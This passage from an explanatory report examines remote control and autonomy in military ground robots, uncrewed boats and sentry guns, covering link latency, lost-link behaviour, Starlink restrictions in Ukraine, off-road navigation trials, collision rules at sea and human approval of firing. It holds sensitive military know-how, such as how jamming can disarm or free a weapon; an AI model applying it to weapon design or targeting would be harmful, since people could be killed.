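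For the next few years the arrangement on Ranger and Mariner looks safer, because navies are still learning how often these ships break down. A navy could keep sailors aboard through harbours and straits and take them off before a battle, but it would have to send a boat or helicopter to collect them from a ship the enemy may already be looking for.

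## The control link, delay and loss of contact

When no one is aboard a ship, people can steer it or fire its weapons only through the control link. Ground vehicles and sentry guns depend on their links in the same way. Delay in the link limits how fast a machine can safely travel and how well its operator can shoot. Designers also have to plan for what happens when the link fails.

### One picture and one command

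Suppose a UGV is driving down a track when a soldier steps out from behind a wall. An onboard computer compresses the camera's picture so that the link can carry it, and the picture is sent in pieces. A computer at the operator's station collects the pieces, waits briefly for late ones and displays the picture. The operator sees the soldier, takes perhaps a second to react, and brakes. The braking command is only a few numbers, so it usually travels faster than the picture. The brakes then need a moment to respond.

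Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs*, simulated a remotely driven army truck with delays of 0.6 seconds for the picture and 0.3 seconds for the command. They put the delay in the truck's own machinery at about 0.1 seconds. Mechanical delay can be much longer, and a faster network doesn't help much if the steering is slow. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a trial over a mobile network, the combined delay from the network and the steering system was usually low but could reach 0.75 seconds. The researchers considered the vehicle safe only below 20 km/h.

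### Radio, cable and satellite

| Link | Reach | Data rate | Delay, there and back | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | About 7 km for one Ukrainian network | Falls with distance and obstacles | Often short, but 0.9 s in one older system | Terrain, buildings, jamming |
| Airborne relay | Up to about 30 km | Similar to direct radio | Slightly longer | Loss of the aircraft, jamming |
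| Fibre-optic cable | Length of the cable | Very high | Almost none | Snags and cuts |
| High-orbit satellite | Most of the world | Moderate | About 0.75 s, in some cases 2 s or more | Jamming, blocked view of the sky |
| Low-orbit satellite | Wherever the company provides service | High, but shared | Short | Crowding, jamming, the company's decisions |

A ground robot's antenna is close to the ground, so hills, trees and buildings easily block a direct radio signal. CEPA reported a range of 7 km for a Ukrainian unit using a mesh network, in which each radio passes on signals from the others. A small aircraft carrying a transmitter above the obstacles can extend the range to 30 km. The unit sometimes also sends a second robot ahead as a relay. Even so, the network cannot cover some forests, and soldiers there carry supplies the last stretch by hand.

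Blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut a fibre-optic cable, according to RAND. Brave1 tested seven cable-controlled unmanned ground vehicles in spring 2025. According to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025), the vehicles withstood jamming but stalled when their cables caught on debris and vegetation. A sentry gun's cable is safer because engineers can bury it.

The delay over a satellite link depends largely on the satellite's height. Traditional communications satellites orbit about 36,000 km above the equator. The picture has to travel up and back down, and so does the command, so the signals cover about 144,000 km in all. That takes nearly half a second at the speed of light, before any equipment adds its own delay. Zheng and colleagues cite a measured delay of about 0.75 seconds between Washington and California. *Long Distance Teleoperation*, from NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon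 University, mentions two seconds or more. Starlink's satellites orbit at about 550 km, so the same four trips take around a hundredth of a second.

Mobile phone networks are another option away from the front, but an army cannot count on working masts near the enemy. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports average 4G delays of 183 milliseconds for video and about 110 for commands. Delays over 5G range from 60 to 260 milliseconds. Many driving experiments assume delays of this size.

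### What half a second means

With half a second of latency, a vehicle at 20 km/h travels about 2.8 metres before the operator's response reaches it. In that time, a boat at 40 knots travels about 10 metres and a walking person about 0.75 metres. If the operator also needs a second to react, the vehicle travels more than eight metres before it begins to brake.

Delay makes steering unstable as well as late. The driver turns, sees no response and turns further. By the time the picture shows the vehicle turning, it has turned too far, and the correction arrives late too. Slowing down helps, because at 5 km/h the vehicle travels only 0.7 metres in half a second, but it then spends four times as long on a road watched by enemy drones as it would at 20 km/h. For a boat, a 10-metre error could cause a collision beside a quay or a fishing boat, but it hardly matters on open water, where a boat attacking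 a corvette more than 50 metres long may still hit it.

Because 0.75 metres is more than the width of a person, an operator who aims at someone walking across the picture will probably shoot behind them. A gunner standing at the weapon sees where the person is now, but also has to aim ahead, since a heavy machine-gun bullet takes more than a second to travel a kilometre. Software on the gun can correct much of the aiming error by tracking the person without waiting for the link.

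Even with tracking, the operator decides from a delayed picture. A person can drop a rifle in half a second, and the operator may approve the shot while the screen still shows the person holding it. A designer can reduce this risk by displaying the age of the picture and blocking the trigger when it is too old. The age limit would have to be short at a busy checkpoint, where somebody else can easily step into the line of fire.

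### How much delay drivers can handle

People seem to cope fairly well with a steady delay of about 150 milliseconds. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) had 29 students drive through a simulated town with pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles to overtake. Completion times and reported workload were not significantly worse at 150 milliseconds than at 50. There were no crashes at 50 milliseconds and three in each of the two conditions at 150, too few to tell whether the extra delay made driving less safe.

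*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that performance fell at slightly longer delays. Ten volunteers steered a simulated robot with a joystick at delays from zero to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a way that suggests greater mental effort. An operator might therefore steer well for a few minutes at such a delay but tire during a five-hour mission, although the experiment did not test this.

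Musicant and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment by Mark Brudnak, a US Army engineer, in which a 500-millisecond delay cut drivers' speed by 30 per cent and increased their deviation from the path by 148 per cent. Brudnak then gave them a predictive display, which shows the vehicle's estimated current position instead of its old one. The reported changes imply that, compared with driving with no delay, drivers using the display reached about 90 per cent of the speed but still strayed about 60 per cent further from the path.

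Zheng and colleagues tested a longer delay, about 0.9 seconds, on 19 drivers of the simulated army truck. The drivers finished the 810-metre track only about 5 per cent more slowly than without delay, but their error in following its centre line roughly doubled. They still averaged more than 45 km/h, so the truck travelled about 12 metres in that 0.9 seconds. Prediction software reduced the error to about 50 per cent above the no-delay level.

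This result seems to contradict Kamtam and colleagues, who cite a threshold of 700 milliseconds, above which timely control is nearly impossible. But Zheng's drivers trained for up to an hour and drove on a track 10 metres wide, with wide shoulders and no traffic. The researchers also excluded two people who still could not cope after training. Real roads would be harder, especially those with craters and mines.

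Sources also disagree about how much a delay of 170 milliseconds matters. Kamtam and colleagues cite it as a level below which delay has only a minor effect, whereas *TORIS* (2013), a paper on a driving aid for ground robots, reports a significant loss of performance at that delay. Speed probably explains much of the difference. In one experiment that found 170 milliseconds seriously impaired driving, people drove at 55 miles an hour, so the vehicle moved about four metres during the delay. At 20 km/h it would have moved less than one metre. A single maximum delay for every machine therefore makes little sense.

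*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) summarises research that found varying delays harder to learn than steady ones. Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, but their varying delay mostly stayed within a few hundredths of a second of its average. The delay on a congested or partly jammed link could vary far more.

Delay also impairs remote software that drives in place of a person. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, ran 180 simulations in which a program used delayed video to steer a car at 30 km/h. The program completed every route with a video delay of 150 milliseconds but fewer than half with 225 milliseconds, because the car began to swing from side to side. A human driver might have anticipated the bends better. Software on the vehicle can respond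 at once, which is one reason to move some of the driving there.

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 showed how badly a control link can fail outside a test range. The vehicle, about the size of a small tank and armed with a 30 mm cannon, was designed to be controlled from up to three kilometres away. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) describes how it performed when the army tried it in Syria, citing an April 2018 conference talk by Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute. According to Anisimov, the link worked only over 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

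Anisimov did not say how many hours the trials lasted, so the rate of link failures can't be calculated. But the short range alone defeated much of the vehicle's purpose. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* points out that the control vehicle would probably come under fire at such distances. It attributes the short range to terrain and buildings, which block signals to ground vehicles much more than to high-flying drones, so even an enemy without jammers could benefit.

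The gun had problems too. Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019) mentions "significant delays" after fire commands, which made briefly visible targets hard to hit. The link may have caused some of the delay, but Bendett also lists failures in the cannon itself. The Uran-9 could fire the cannon only when stationary, and its suspension kept breaking, so a better link would not have fixed all its faults.

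Anisimov concluded that such vehicles should attack fixed, well-defended positions, preferably from a stationary place and with repair crews nearby. Ukraine's explosive carriers and gun robots now do similar work, but they are much cheaper and have better control links.

### Starlink and the block on Russian use

SpaceX's Starlink allowed Ukrainian ground robots to operate beyond the range of a nearby radio. A technician in NC13 told Washington Monthly that "you could operate this robot from New York". In Noone's account, Robert Tollast says Starlink's rapid switching between high frequencies helps it withstand jamming, though it is "not impervious".

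Starlink also delivers fewer pictures a second when the network is crowded, so the operator has to drive slowly enough to notice a tree or a mine in time. Andriy Dovbenko, who runs a Ukrainian technology network, says in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* that so many terminals operate near the front that robots can travel at only about 10 km/h. At that speed, a vehicle needs up to two hours to travel 12 miles (19 km).

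Russian troops used Starlink too, although SpaceX has never officially sold it in Russia. They obtained terminals through other countries and front men, and by the end of 2025 they had attached some to attack drones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By 31 January 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX had responded by blocking terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, and on 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "whitelist" of registered terminals that would keep working, The Insider reports. Ground robots are too slow for the speed limit to affect them, so only the whitelist mattered for Russia's ground vehicles.

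Blocking Russian forces' Starlink terminals seems to have had a considerable effect. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian attacks fell in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). In March a Ukrainian commander said that many Russian ground robots were now controlled by soldiers beside them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*. Both sources were on Ukraine's side, but The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* also describes complaints from Russian military bloggers, who had little reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success. It is less certain how long the disruption will last, because Russia immediately began to look for ways round the block.

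Ukraine depends on the same company. Its soldiers had to register their terminals or lose service, and a mistake on the list could have cut off Ukrainian robots as well as Russian ones. SpaceX could also change the speed limit or the area it covers, by choice or under government pressure. The Kyiv Independent's *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* recalls that Ukraine has already had a political standoff with Musk. A technical fault could stop thousands of vehicles at once, much as the loss of one control system could disable many guns at the Gaza fence.

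Ukrainian crews still need radio backups and airborne relays, according to the Lowy Institute. A backup signal too weak to carry good video may still be enough to command a robot to stop, hold fire or return, which would save many vehicles even though the mission would be lost.

### What the machine does when contact fails

A link often fails only in part. The picture may freeze while commands still get through, or an operator may see a vehicle heading towards people and be unable to stop it. *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications* (Witus, Hunt and Janicki, 2011) describes a system with an emergency stop for when the commands and the video fell out of step. The system also tightened the limits on the operator's commands as the delay grew.

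Designers have to choose how long a silence counts as a lost link. If every half-second gap stops the vehicle, it may never get through a wood. If the limit is ten seconds, a vehicle at 20 km/h can travel 56 metres with nobody in control. The machine can respond in stages, holding fire at once, slowing down after a second or so, and turning back after a few minutes. When contact returns, it should discard old commands, or a delayed order to fire could take effect after the target has changed.

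| Behaviour | Sentry gun | Ground vehicle | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The barrel may stay pointed at people | Drones find it standing in the open | Wind and current carry it towards rocks or an enemy shore |
| Hold fire | Attackers can cross the line | It cannot protect itself or nearby soldiers | It cannot keep boarders away |
| Retrace its route | Does not apply | It may meet new mines or lead drones to its crew | The enemy may follow it home |
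| Continue to a set point | Does not apply | It may hit people or fall into a crater | It may collide with other vessels |
| Continue the mission | It may fire with nobody watching | It may attack people who are surrendering | It may hit the wrong ship |

When a civilian car loses its connection, stopping is usually the best choice. Kamtam and colleagues cite British guidance that an automated vehicle should be able to bring itself to a safe stop when this happens. On a Ukrainian battlefield, stopping may give a drone more time to attack. Retracing the route often looks better, because the vehicle got through a few minutes earlier and will probably regain the signal on the way back. However, the vehicle needs to know its position to retrace its route, and the enemy may be jamming satellite positioning as well.

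A boat can't stop in the same sense, because with its engine off it drifts almost two kilometres an hour in a one-knot current. Holding position under power or sailing to an agreed point in open water seems safer, provided the boat can avoid other vessels. Melon Robotics, an online guide, gives similar advice for underwater survey vehicles, which can continue if their route is known to be clear but should turn back if continuing without contact is too risky.

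Continuing the mission after losing the link is most dangerous when the machine is itself the weapon. In summer 2025, Russian soldiers under attack from NC13's ground robots and drones held up a cardboard sign asking to surrender. The operators saw the sign on camera and watched the soldiers leave their dugout. If a robot carrying explosives had lost its link and kept following its last instructions, it would have driven on into the dugout.

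The software that handles a lost link can also fail. NREC's *Safety for UGVs* describes a separate safety monitor that can slow or stop a vehicle that breaks a safety rule, even if the vehicle's main software does not respond. This seems sensible, particularly for an armed vehicle, but somebody still has to choose the rule. If the monitor always stops the vehicle, it would protect people on a training ground, but at the front the vehicle would probably be lost.

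### Jamming and the pressure for autonomy

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let machines do more by themselves. A machine that needs constant instructions becomes useless when an enemy blocks them, but one that can navigate by itself may still finish its journey. Tollast expects Ukraine to work hard on full autonomy if Russia and China find cheaper ways to block Starlink, and thinks Ukraine will "probably crack the problem at scale". RAND says ground robots can currently do only certain tasks by themselves.

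This argument is much stronger for driving than for shooting. If a supply cart loses contact and drives itself home badly, the army usually loses only the cart. If a gun starts to choose its own targets whenever it loses contact, an enemy with a jammer can decide when it operates without supervision, perhaps while civilians or friendly soldiers are in front of it.

An enemy who knows that a gun holds fire when it loses contact can disarm it by jamming the link. This is a serious weakness in a large attack, and an army may be tempted to risk autonomous fire where it believes no civilians remain. But that belief may be hours old, and nobody can check it through the gun's cameras while the link is down. An army can make holding fire less dangerous with separate control routes and soldiers nearby, which would have helped at the Gaza fence, but it has no comparable way to undo a shot at the wrong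 person.

Testa, a US Army engineer interviewed in Mobility Engineering's *Killer Robots*, argues that robust, real-time remote control should be the main priority for any vehicle. Safety specialists who briefed NDIA, the American defence industry association, listed loss of communications and loss of control of weapons among their typical concerns. They also found no meaningful safety guidance on "fail safe autonomy", or how a partly autonomous machine should fail safely. American policy restricts what a semi-autonomous weapon may attack after losing contact, but designers still have to work out the details.

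The link may fail just after the operator approves a shot. If the gun fires within a fraction of a second, it is carrying out a fresh human decision. After ten seconds, the target may have surrendered or moved behind a child, and the operator can no longer cancel. An approval that expires after a second or two would allow the immediate shot and block the delayed one, though it would sometimes also block a shot at an attacker who had only ducked behind a wall.

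## Driving and steering without a person at the controls

If onboard software does the driving, the operator can send a destination instead of a stream of steering commands, and the machine depends less on its control link.

### From a position to a path

If satellite positioning is down, a UGV sent to a farmhouse two kilometres away has to estimate its position from its own movements. It can count the turns of its wheels and measure its acceleration and rotation, but wheels slip in mud and small errors add up. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, helps because comparing one scan with the next shows how far the vehicle has moved. If the estimate still drifts by 1 per cent of the distance travelled, the vehicle will be 20 metres out at the farmhouse, enough to miss a gate, and 200 metres out after a 20-kilometre supply run. It can correct the error by matching landmarks to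 a stored map, unless shelling has destroyed them.

The vehicle also needs a map of the ground just ahead. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested on a full-size all-terrain vehicle. Its map covers a box around the vehicle, 100 metres long and wide and 20 metres high, divided into cells 40 centimetres across and 10 centimetres high. The lidar supplies the shapes, and image-recognition software adds what the camera picture suggests is in each cell, such as trail or vegetation. Bushes and rises hide much of the box, so the software estimates what is in the gaps. It learned to do this by comparing incomplete maps from recordings with the fuller maps available once the vehicle had driven past.

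The software then gives every square of ground a penalty and a maximum speed. It learned the penalties from recordings of expert driving at one test site. The training treated the drivers' routes as good ones and adjusted the penalties until the software's routes resembled them. The software therefore also learned the drivers' habits. An expert at a test site will usually prefer a clear trail, but near the front the enemy may have mined such a trail.

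The software simulates many possible paths. For each, it adds up the penalties assigned to the squares along the way and a further penalty for finishing far from the goal. It rejects paths that break the speed limits and chooses the remaining path with the lowest total. The onboard computer updated the map and its penalties about five times a second, so at its top speed of 7.7 metres a second the vehicle travelled about a metre and a half between updates.

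The software can only estimate how hard each square is to cross, so it predicts a range. A cautious setting gives more weight to the worse outcomes in that range. Triest and colleagues made the vehicle more cautious when it was moving fast and less cautious when it was making little progress. Less caution helps a vehicle that has stopped at a harmless bush, but if the vehicle is carrying explosives, it may be better to call the operator.

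In these tests, a safety operator watched the vehicle and took over if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. Software that requests help has to detect such situations itself, which is difficult when it encounters something new, because it may wrongly rate its path as safe and not request help. The training data contained no traffic cones, and the software planned a path straight through a group of them without the cautious setting, but drove round them through the grass with it.

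### Why open country is harder than a road

Roads are fairly smooth, have clear edges and are usually mapped accurately. In open country, an object's shape is often a poor guide to whether a vehicle can drive over it. Tall grass reflects laser pulses much as a solid obstacle does, so software that judges by shape alone may refuse to enter it, which Triest and colleagues call a well-known failure. Software can learn from camera images that grass gives way, but the vehicle may then hit a stump hidden in the grass.

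Ditches and craters are hard to see because most of the hole is below the line of sight. NC13's explosive carriers are about 60 centimetres tall. From 20 metres away, a camera at that height sees only the top three centimetres of the far wall of a ditch one metre wide. From five metres away, it sees the top 12 centimetres, but a carrier travelling at 15 km/h reaches the edge just over a second later.

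Mud can look like firm ground, and a vehicle may get stuck even if its software recognises the mud. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports that people had to intervene eight times during a long test drive. The paper attributes five of the interventions to tyres slipping on wet ground, so different tyres might have prevented more of them than better software. Two others involved small trees that were outside the camera's view and hidden from the lidar by the pillars holding the sensors. The eighth happened because the software had smoothed out the tight turns the vehicle needed to make between trees.

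The fibre-optic cable that lies across the Ukrainian front is a particularly awkward obstacle. A single strand is far too thin to show up in a map with 40-centimetre cells, but enough cable could presumably wind round an axle and stop a vehicle.

### What the off-road trials found

The best-known American effort is RACER, which DARPA began in 2021. In one early experiment, vehicles completed more than 55 driverless runs of roughly 6 to 18 kilometres at up to 40 km/h, according to Army Technology's *DARPA's uncrewed combat RACER completes first off-road test*. In late 2023, two teams tested their software in military training areas in Texas that were new to them, without practising before the official courses. Over more than 30 runs, two-ton vehicles with nobody on board covered more than 240 kilometres among trees, ditches and creeks, at up to 48 km/h, and did equally well at night. These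 figures come from DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), which counts only successful runs. It mentions a goal of higher average speeds with fewer interventions but doesn't report average speeds or the number of interventions, so it is hard to tell how much help the vehicles needed.

By the end of 2025, the vehicles could drive without satellite positioning or a pre-mapped route, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). That November, American soldiers used them for long-range reconnaissance in a mock battle. Programme manager Stuart Young said that retraining the software for new terrain took a day instead of weeks. DARPA compares the software to a driver who expects the road to continue beyond the crest of a hill. This assumption usually holds, but it can fail near a front line, where a shell may have recently damaged the road.

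DARPA's announcement is partly an appeal to investors, and one of its headings reads "No Babysitter Needed". The army's description is more modest, with Davis (2025) calling the vehicle "semi-autonomous" in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*.

University trials are much shorter but often give more detail about failures. Triest and colleagues compared four versions of their driving software on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course with vegetation and man-made obstacles. Average speeds ranged from 16 to 19 km/h. The fastest version needed one intervention to prevent or deal with a collision. The cautious version also needed one, but it avoided all the man-made obstacles. The slowest version, which did not estimate the hidden parts of the map, needed four.

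The paper claims its methods can cut navigation errors by 80 per cent. But that figure appears to come from one run of each version, so the fall from four interventions to one could be partly luck. Shaban also works for Field AI, a company that grew out of DARPA-funded research. Even one intervention every 1.4 kilometres would mean about 14 on a 20-kilometre supply run. The researchers deliberately made their course difficult, so an ordinary route might need fewer, but a real supply route could also have mines and enemy drones.

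Trials also differ in what they count as an intervention. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) counts one as soon as the vehicle commits to a route it cannot finish without doubling back. Triest and colleagues' operator waited until the vehicle stopped making progress, so a vehicle that found its own way out of a dead end would have avoided an intervention. An army would probably learn more about wasted time from the first definition, but the second is a better measure of how often somebody has to take the controls.

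Other projects have tested higher speeds under easier conditions. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) studied driving over rugged ground at 14 to 36 km/h, including the risk of rolling over. The researchers gave the software a scan of the terrain beforehand and simulated speeds that were unsafe for the real vehicle. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a truck that drove off road at 22 to 36 km/h with all its computing on board. The truck is one-fifth of full size, so a crash is cheaper and less dangerous, but every rock is relatively larger.

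Ukrainian crews still do most of the driving themselves, and cost is probably one reason. Triest and colleagues' vehicle carried a lidar and a laptop with a powerful graphics processor, which would add noticeably to the price of a $10,000 vehicle that may be destroyed within a week. Lidar also emits light that an enemy with a suitable camera might see. For now, it may be more useful to automate small parts of the driving, such as following a clear track between commands or returning along a known route when the vehicle loses contact with its operator.

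### The collision regulations at sea

Uncrewed boats meet other vessels whose crews expect them to follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). These require every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight and hearing and by any other suitable means. An uncrewed boat uses cameras, radar and microphones for this, with or without a person watching the results from ashore. Microphones are useful in fog, when ships sound their horns. Many ships also broadcast their position and course, but small fishing boats often do not.

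When two vessels under engine power can see each other and risk colliding, their duties depend on how they are approaching.

| Encounter | Where the other vessel is | Who keeps clear | Normal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Ahead, on a nearly opposite course | Both | Each turns right |
| Crossing | On one side, crossing ahead | The vessel with the other on its right | It avoids passing in front, and the other holds its course and speed |
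| Overtaking | In front, moving more slowly | The overtaking vessel | It passes on either side with enough room |

Software needs exact boundaries to apply these rules, but the COLREGs describe a head-on encounter in words such as "nearly ahead". *Staying on Spec* (2026) defines this as a sector of 10 degrees on either side of the bow, and treats a vessel approaching from the right outside that sector as crossing. A human officer would hardly distinguish a ship at 9 degrees from one at 11, but with a fixed boundary, a small sensor error could change which vessel the software assigns to turn.

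### From detection to a turn

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat is heading north at 20 knots when its radar detects a freighter 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 kilometres) away, 37 degrees to the right of the bow and heading west at 15 knots. After the software has tracked it for a minute, the freighter is about 2.1 nautical miles away but still 37 degrees to the right. When another vessel gets closer and its direction from the boat doesn't change, the two are on course to collide, here in five minutes.

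The freighter is on the right, so the patrol boat has to keep clear. Its software compares possible turns and changes of speed. Turning 30 degrees to the right would take the boat behind the freighter, with about 1,200 metres between them at their closest. The freighter's officers could also easily see such a large turn, which the COLREGs ask for where circumstances allow. The boat must then check that it is passing clear as planned before returning to its old course.

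If the software waits until a minute before the collision, the same turn leaves only about 240 metres between the vessels, even if the boat can turn instantly. By then the freighter's officers may also have lost patience and begun a manoeuvre that the software did not predict.

*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports real tests in which two autonomous vessels completed ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without colliding or breaking the rules. In one crossing, the vessel with priority was stationary at first, so the other planned to go straight ahead. Two seconds later, the vessel with priority had gained some speed and the other was turning right to pass behind it. They were side by side at ten seconds and clear of each other at 15.

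The planning software recalculated ten times a second and predicted the other vessel's movements. These predictions were likely to be right because both vessels used the same planner. A fisherman who is hauling in a net or has never learned the rules would be much harder to predict.

### Rules that call for judgement

The COLREGs rely on experienced sailors to interpret them. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) points out that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition. A gap of 240 metres may be ample between two small boats but alarming to the captain of a tanker. Sailors must also take the precautions that good seamanship requires, and they may depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. A programmer cannot easily list every situation in which a vessel should depart from them.

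Encounters among several vessels are harder still. Suppose a ferry approaches our patrol boat from the left while the freighter approaches from the right. The boat has to turn or slow down to keep clear of the freighter, but it also has to hold its course and speed for the ferry. An experienced officer might turn early, before anyone on the ferry relies on the boat's course. According to *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, tests of decision-making have mostly involved only two vessels, and judging compliance becomes "extremely subjective" when several meet. The paper proposes measuring good seamanship instead.

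Other testers have tried to grade software in ways that leave some room for judgement. Heistand and Payne (2025), in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, base their criteria on teachers' marking schemes, so that a navy can tell whether a new version of its software performs better at sea than the last. In an earlier project, MAXCMAS, Rolls-Royce and its partners had maritime instructors assess the software in a ship's bridge simulator as they would a human. They then demonstrated it on an uncrewed vessel at sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Ships Can Use COLREGs Effectively*, which relies on the developers' account.

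This kind of grade can reflect how early and clearly a boat turns, as well as whether it avoids the other vessel. Molina (2024) explains in *Methods for Testing COLREGS Compliance in Autonomous Surface Vehicles* that uncrewed vessels must be predictable to human sailors as well as safe. But an average grade can hide a rare, disastrous mistake, so testers would also want to know how the boat performed in its worst encounter.

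Human crews also make many mistakes. The 2025 review cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions that found breaches of the COLREGs to be the largest contributing factor. Software that never got tired and always applied the basic rules might prevent some of these collisions. However, the analysis covers only collisions, so it cannot show how often crews avoided one by using their judgement.

### The accidents off California

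Two accidents in American tests in 2025 seem to have had little to do with the finer points of seamanship. Jeans, who investigated them for Reuters that August, reports that an uncrewed boat stalled during a naval test off California in July. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its right-hand side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. One boat was from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat hits a wave just before the impact and appears to continue on its course afterwards.

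The other accident happened some weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test. A BlackSea vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water and declined medical attention after being rescued.

A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that software failures and human error combined to cause both accidents. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. This is an obvious risk when one company builds a boat and another supplies the software that drives it. For example, the software might send a stop command that never reaches the engine controls. The Navy and both builders declined to comment, so this explanation rests on one unnamed source.

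After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The Pentagon did not explain why. Because of a series of setbacks, officials also put the Navy office that bought the boats under review. The Navy had already dismissed the admiral in charge after its inspector general upheld a complaint, apparently about a separate matter. Jeans does not report any technical repairs, but the Navy's 2026 trials of medium ships did cover collision avoidance.

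The captain of the support boat was already attached to the uncrewed vessel by a rope, so better collision avoidance would not have protected the captain. A simpler precaution is to disconnect the software from the engine whenever people are working close by, using a switch that they control.

### Who approves the route and answers the call

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code on how people should supervise autonomous civilian ships. The code took effect as voluntary guidance on 1 July, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says a mandatory version should follow in 2032. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It excludes warships, but navies can still borrow from it because uncrewed naval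 vessels need many of the same safeguards as container ships.

Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), one human master is responsible for the ship at any time, and may work ashore if nobody is on board. The navigation software should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. If the ship can no longer operate within its planned limits, it should alert its operators and enter a "fallback state", a safer condition its designers chose beforehand. The operators should also have a simple override that works immediately and is independent of the system it controls. An independent override might help when two pieces of software fail to communicate, as apparently happened off California.

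Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, found a contradiction in a late draft of the code, which defines autonomous functions as those that work without human intervention yet requires people to oversee them and be ready to take over. Friedman therefore doubts that any function can be completely autonomous under the code. In practice, the two requirements are easier to combine than this suggests. A ship can steer itself all night while an officer ashore remains able to intervene, although keeping that officer alert enough to do so is harder.

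On land, if the operator approves only a destination, the software chooses the route. A 100-metre detour round a fallen tree may be harmless on a training ground, but at the front it could take the vehicle into a minefield or towards friendly soldiers. The operator can instead approve a corridor that the vehicle must not leave. A narrow corridor gives the operator more control, but the vehicle will be blocked more often and need the operator's help.

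Designers have to decide when a vehicle should call its operator. It could do so when it finds no passable route inside the corridor, when its wheels keep slipping or when its position becomes too uncertain. A person on the track is also a good reason to call, because driving software may fail to distinguish a farmer from a soldier. At sea, the software could alert the operator when several vessels meet or when another boat does not follow the COLREGs. Each alert interrupts the operator's other work, so designers also have to avoid triggering too many.

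The MASS Code says that operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation and take control, but gives no figure. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) similarly calls for controls and displays that leave the operator enough time for the right action. The time available varies greatly between land and sea. In the crossing with the freighter, the patrol boat could call the operator five minutes before it would collide and wait two minutes for an answer. If none came, it could make the turn by itself and still pass about 730 metres from the freighter.

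A UGV at 20 km/h covers the 50 metres to the edge of its map in nine seconds. It needs part of that time to brake, and an operator who has been watching another screen may need the rest to understand the situation. The vehicle therefore usually has to slow down or stop before it signals the operator for help. Where drones are searching for the vehicle, the operator can save time by approving alternatives beforehand, such as a bridge to use if the ford is blocked.

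Supervising driving and firing separately is important when a vehicle carries a dangerous payload. In October 2025 the US Army fitted a 12-ton RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive charge that clears a path through a minefield. Software can drive such a vehicle to the edge of the minefield without authority to launch the charge. If launching needs a separate human command, the army may lose a vehicle through a navigation error, but the error should not set off an explosion in the wrong place. Keeping a gun locked while the vehicle travels similarly should stop a navigation error from causing it to fire in the wrong place, although the vehicle cannot defend itself until an operator unlocks the gun.

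A supply cart could reasonably use a quiet road behind the front with nobody watching its camera. A vehicle carrying a loaded gun or explosives on the same road should have an operator who watches throughout the journey and can stop it and warn people away. Even a locked gun or an unarmed charge is dangerous if the vehicle stops beside a house and children climb on it.

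## Finding, identifying and firing on targets

Once a vehicle is in position and an operator has unlocked its gun, software on current systems does much of the searching, tracking and aiming, while a person usually gives the order to fire. That order may cover a single shot at one person or every shot into a wood for the next ten minutes.

### From a warm shape to an aimed gun

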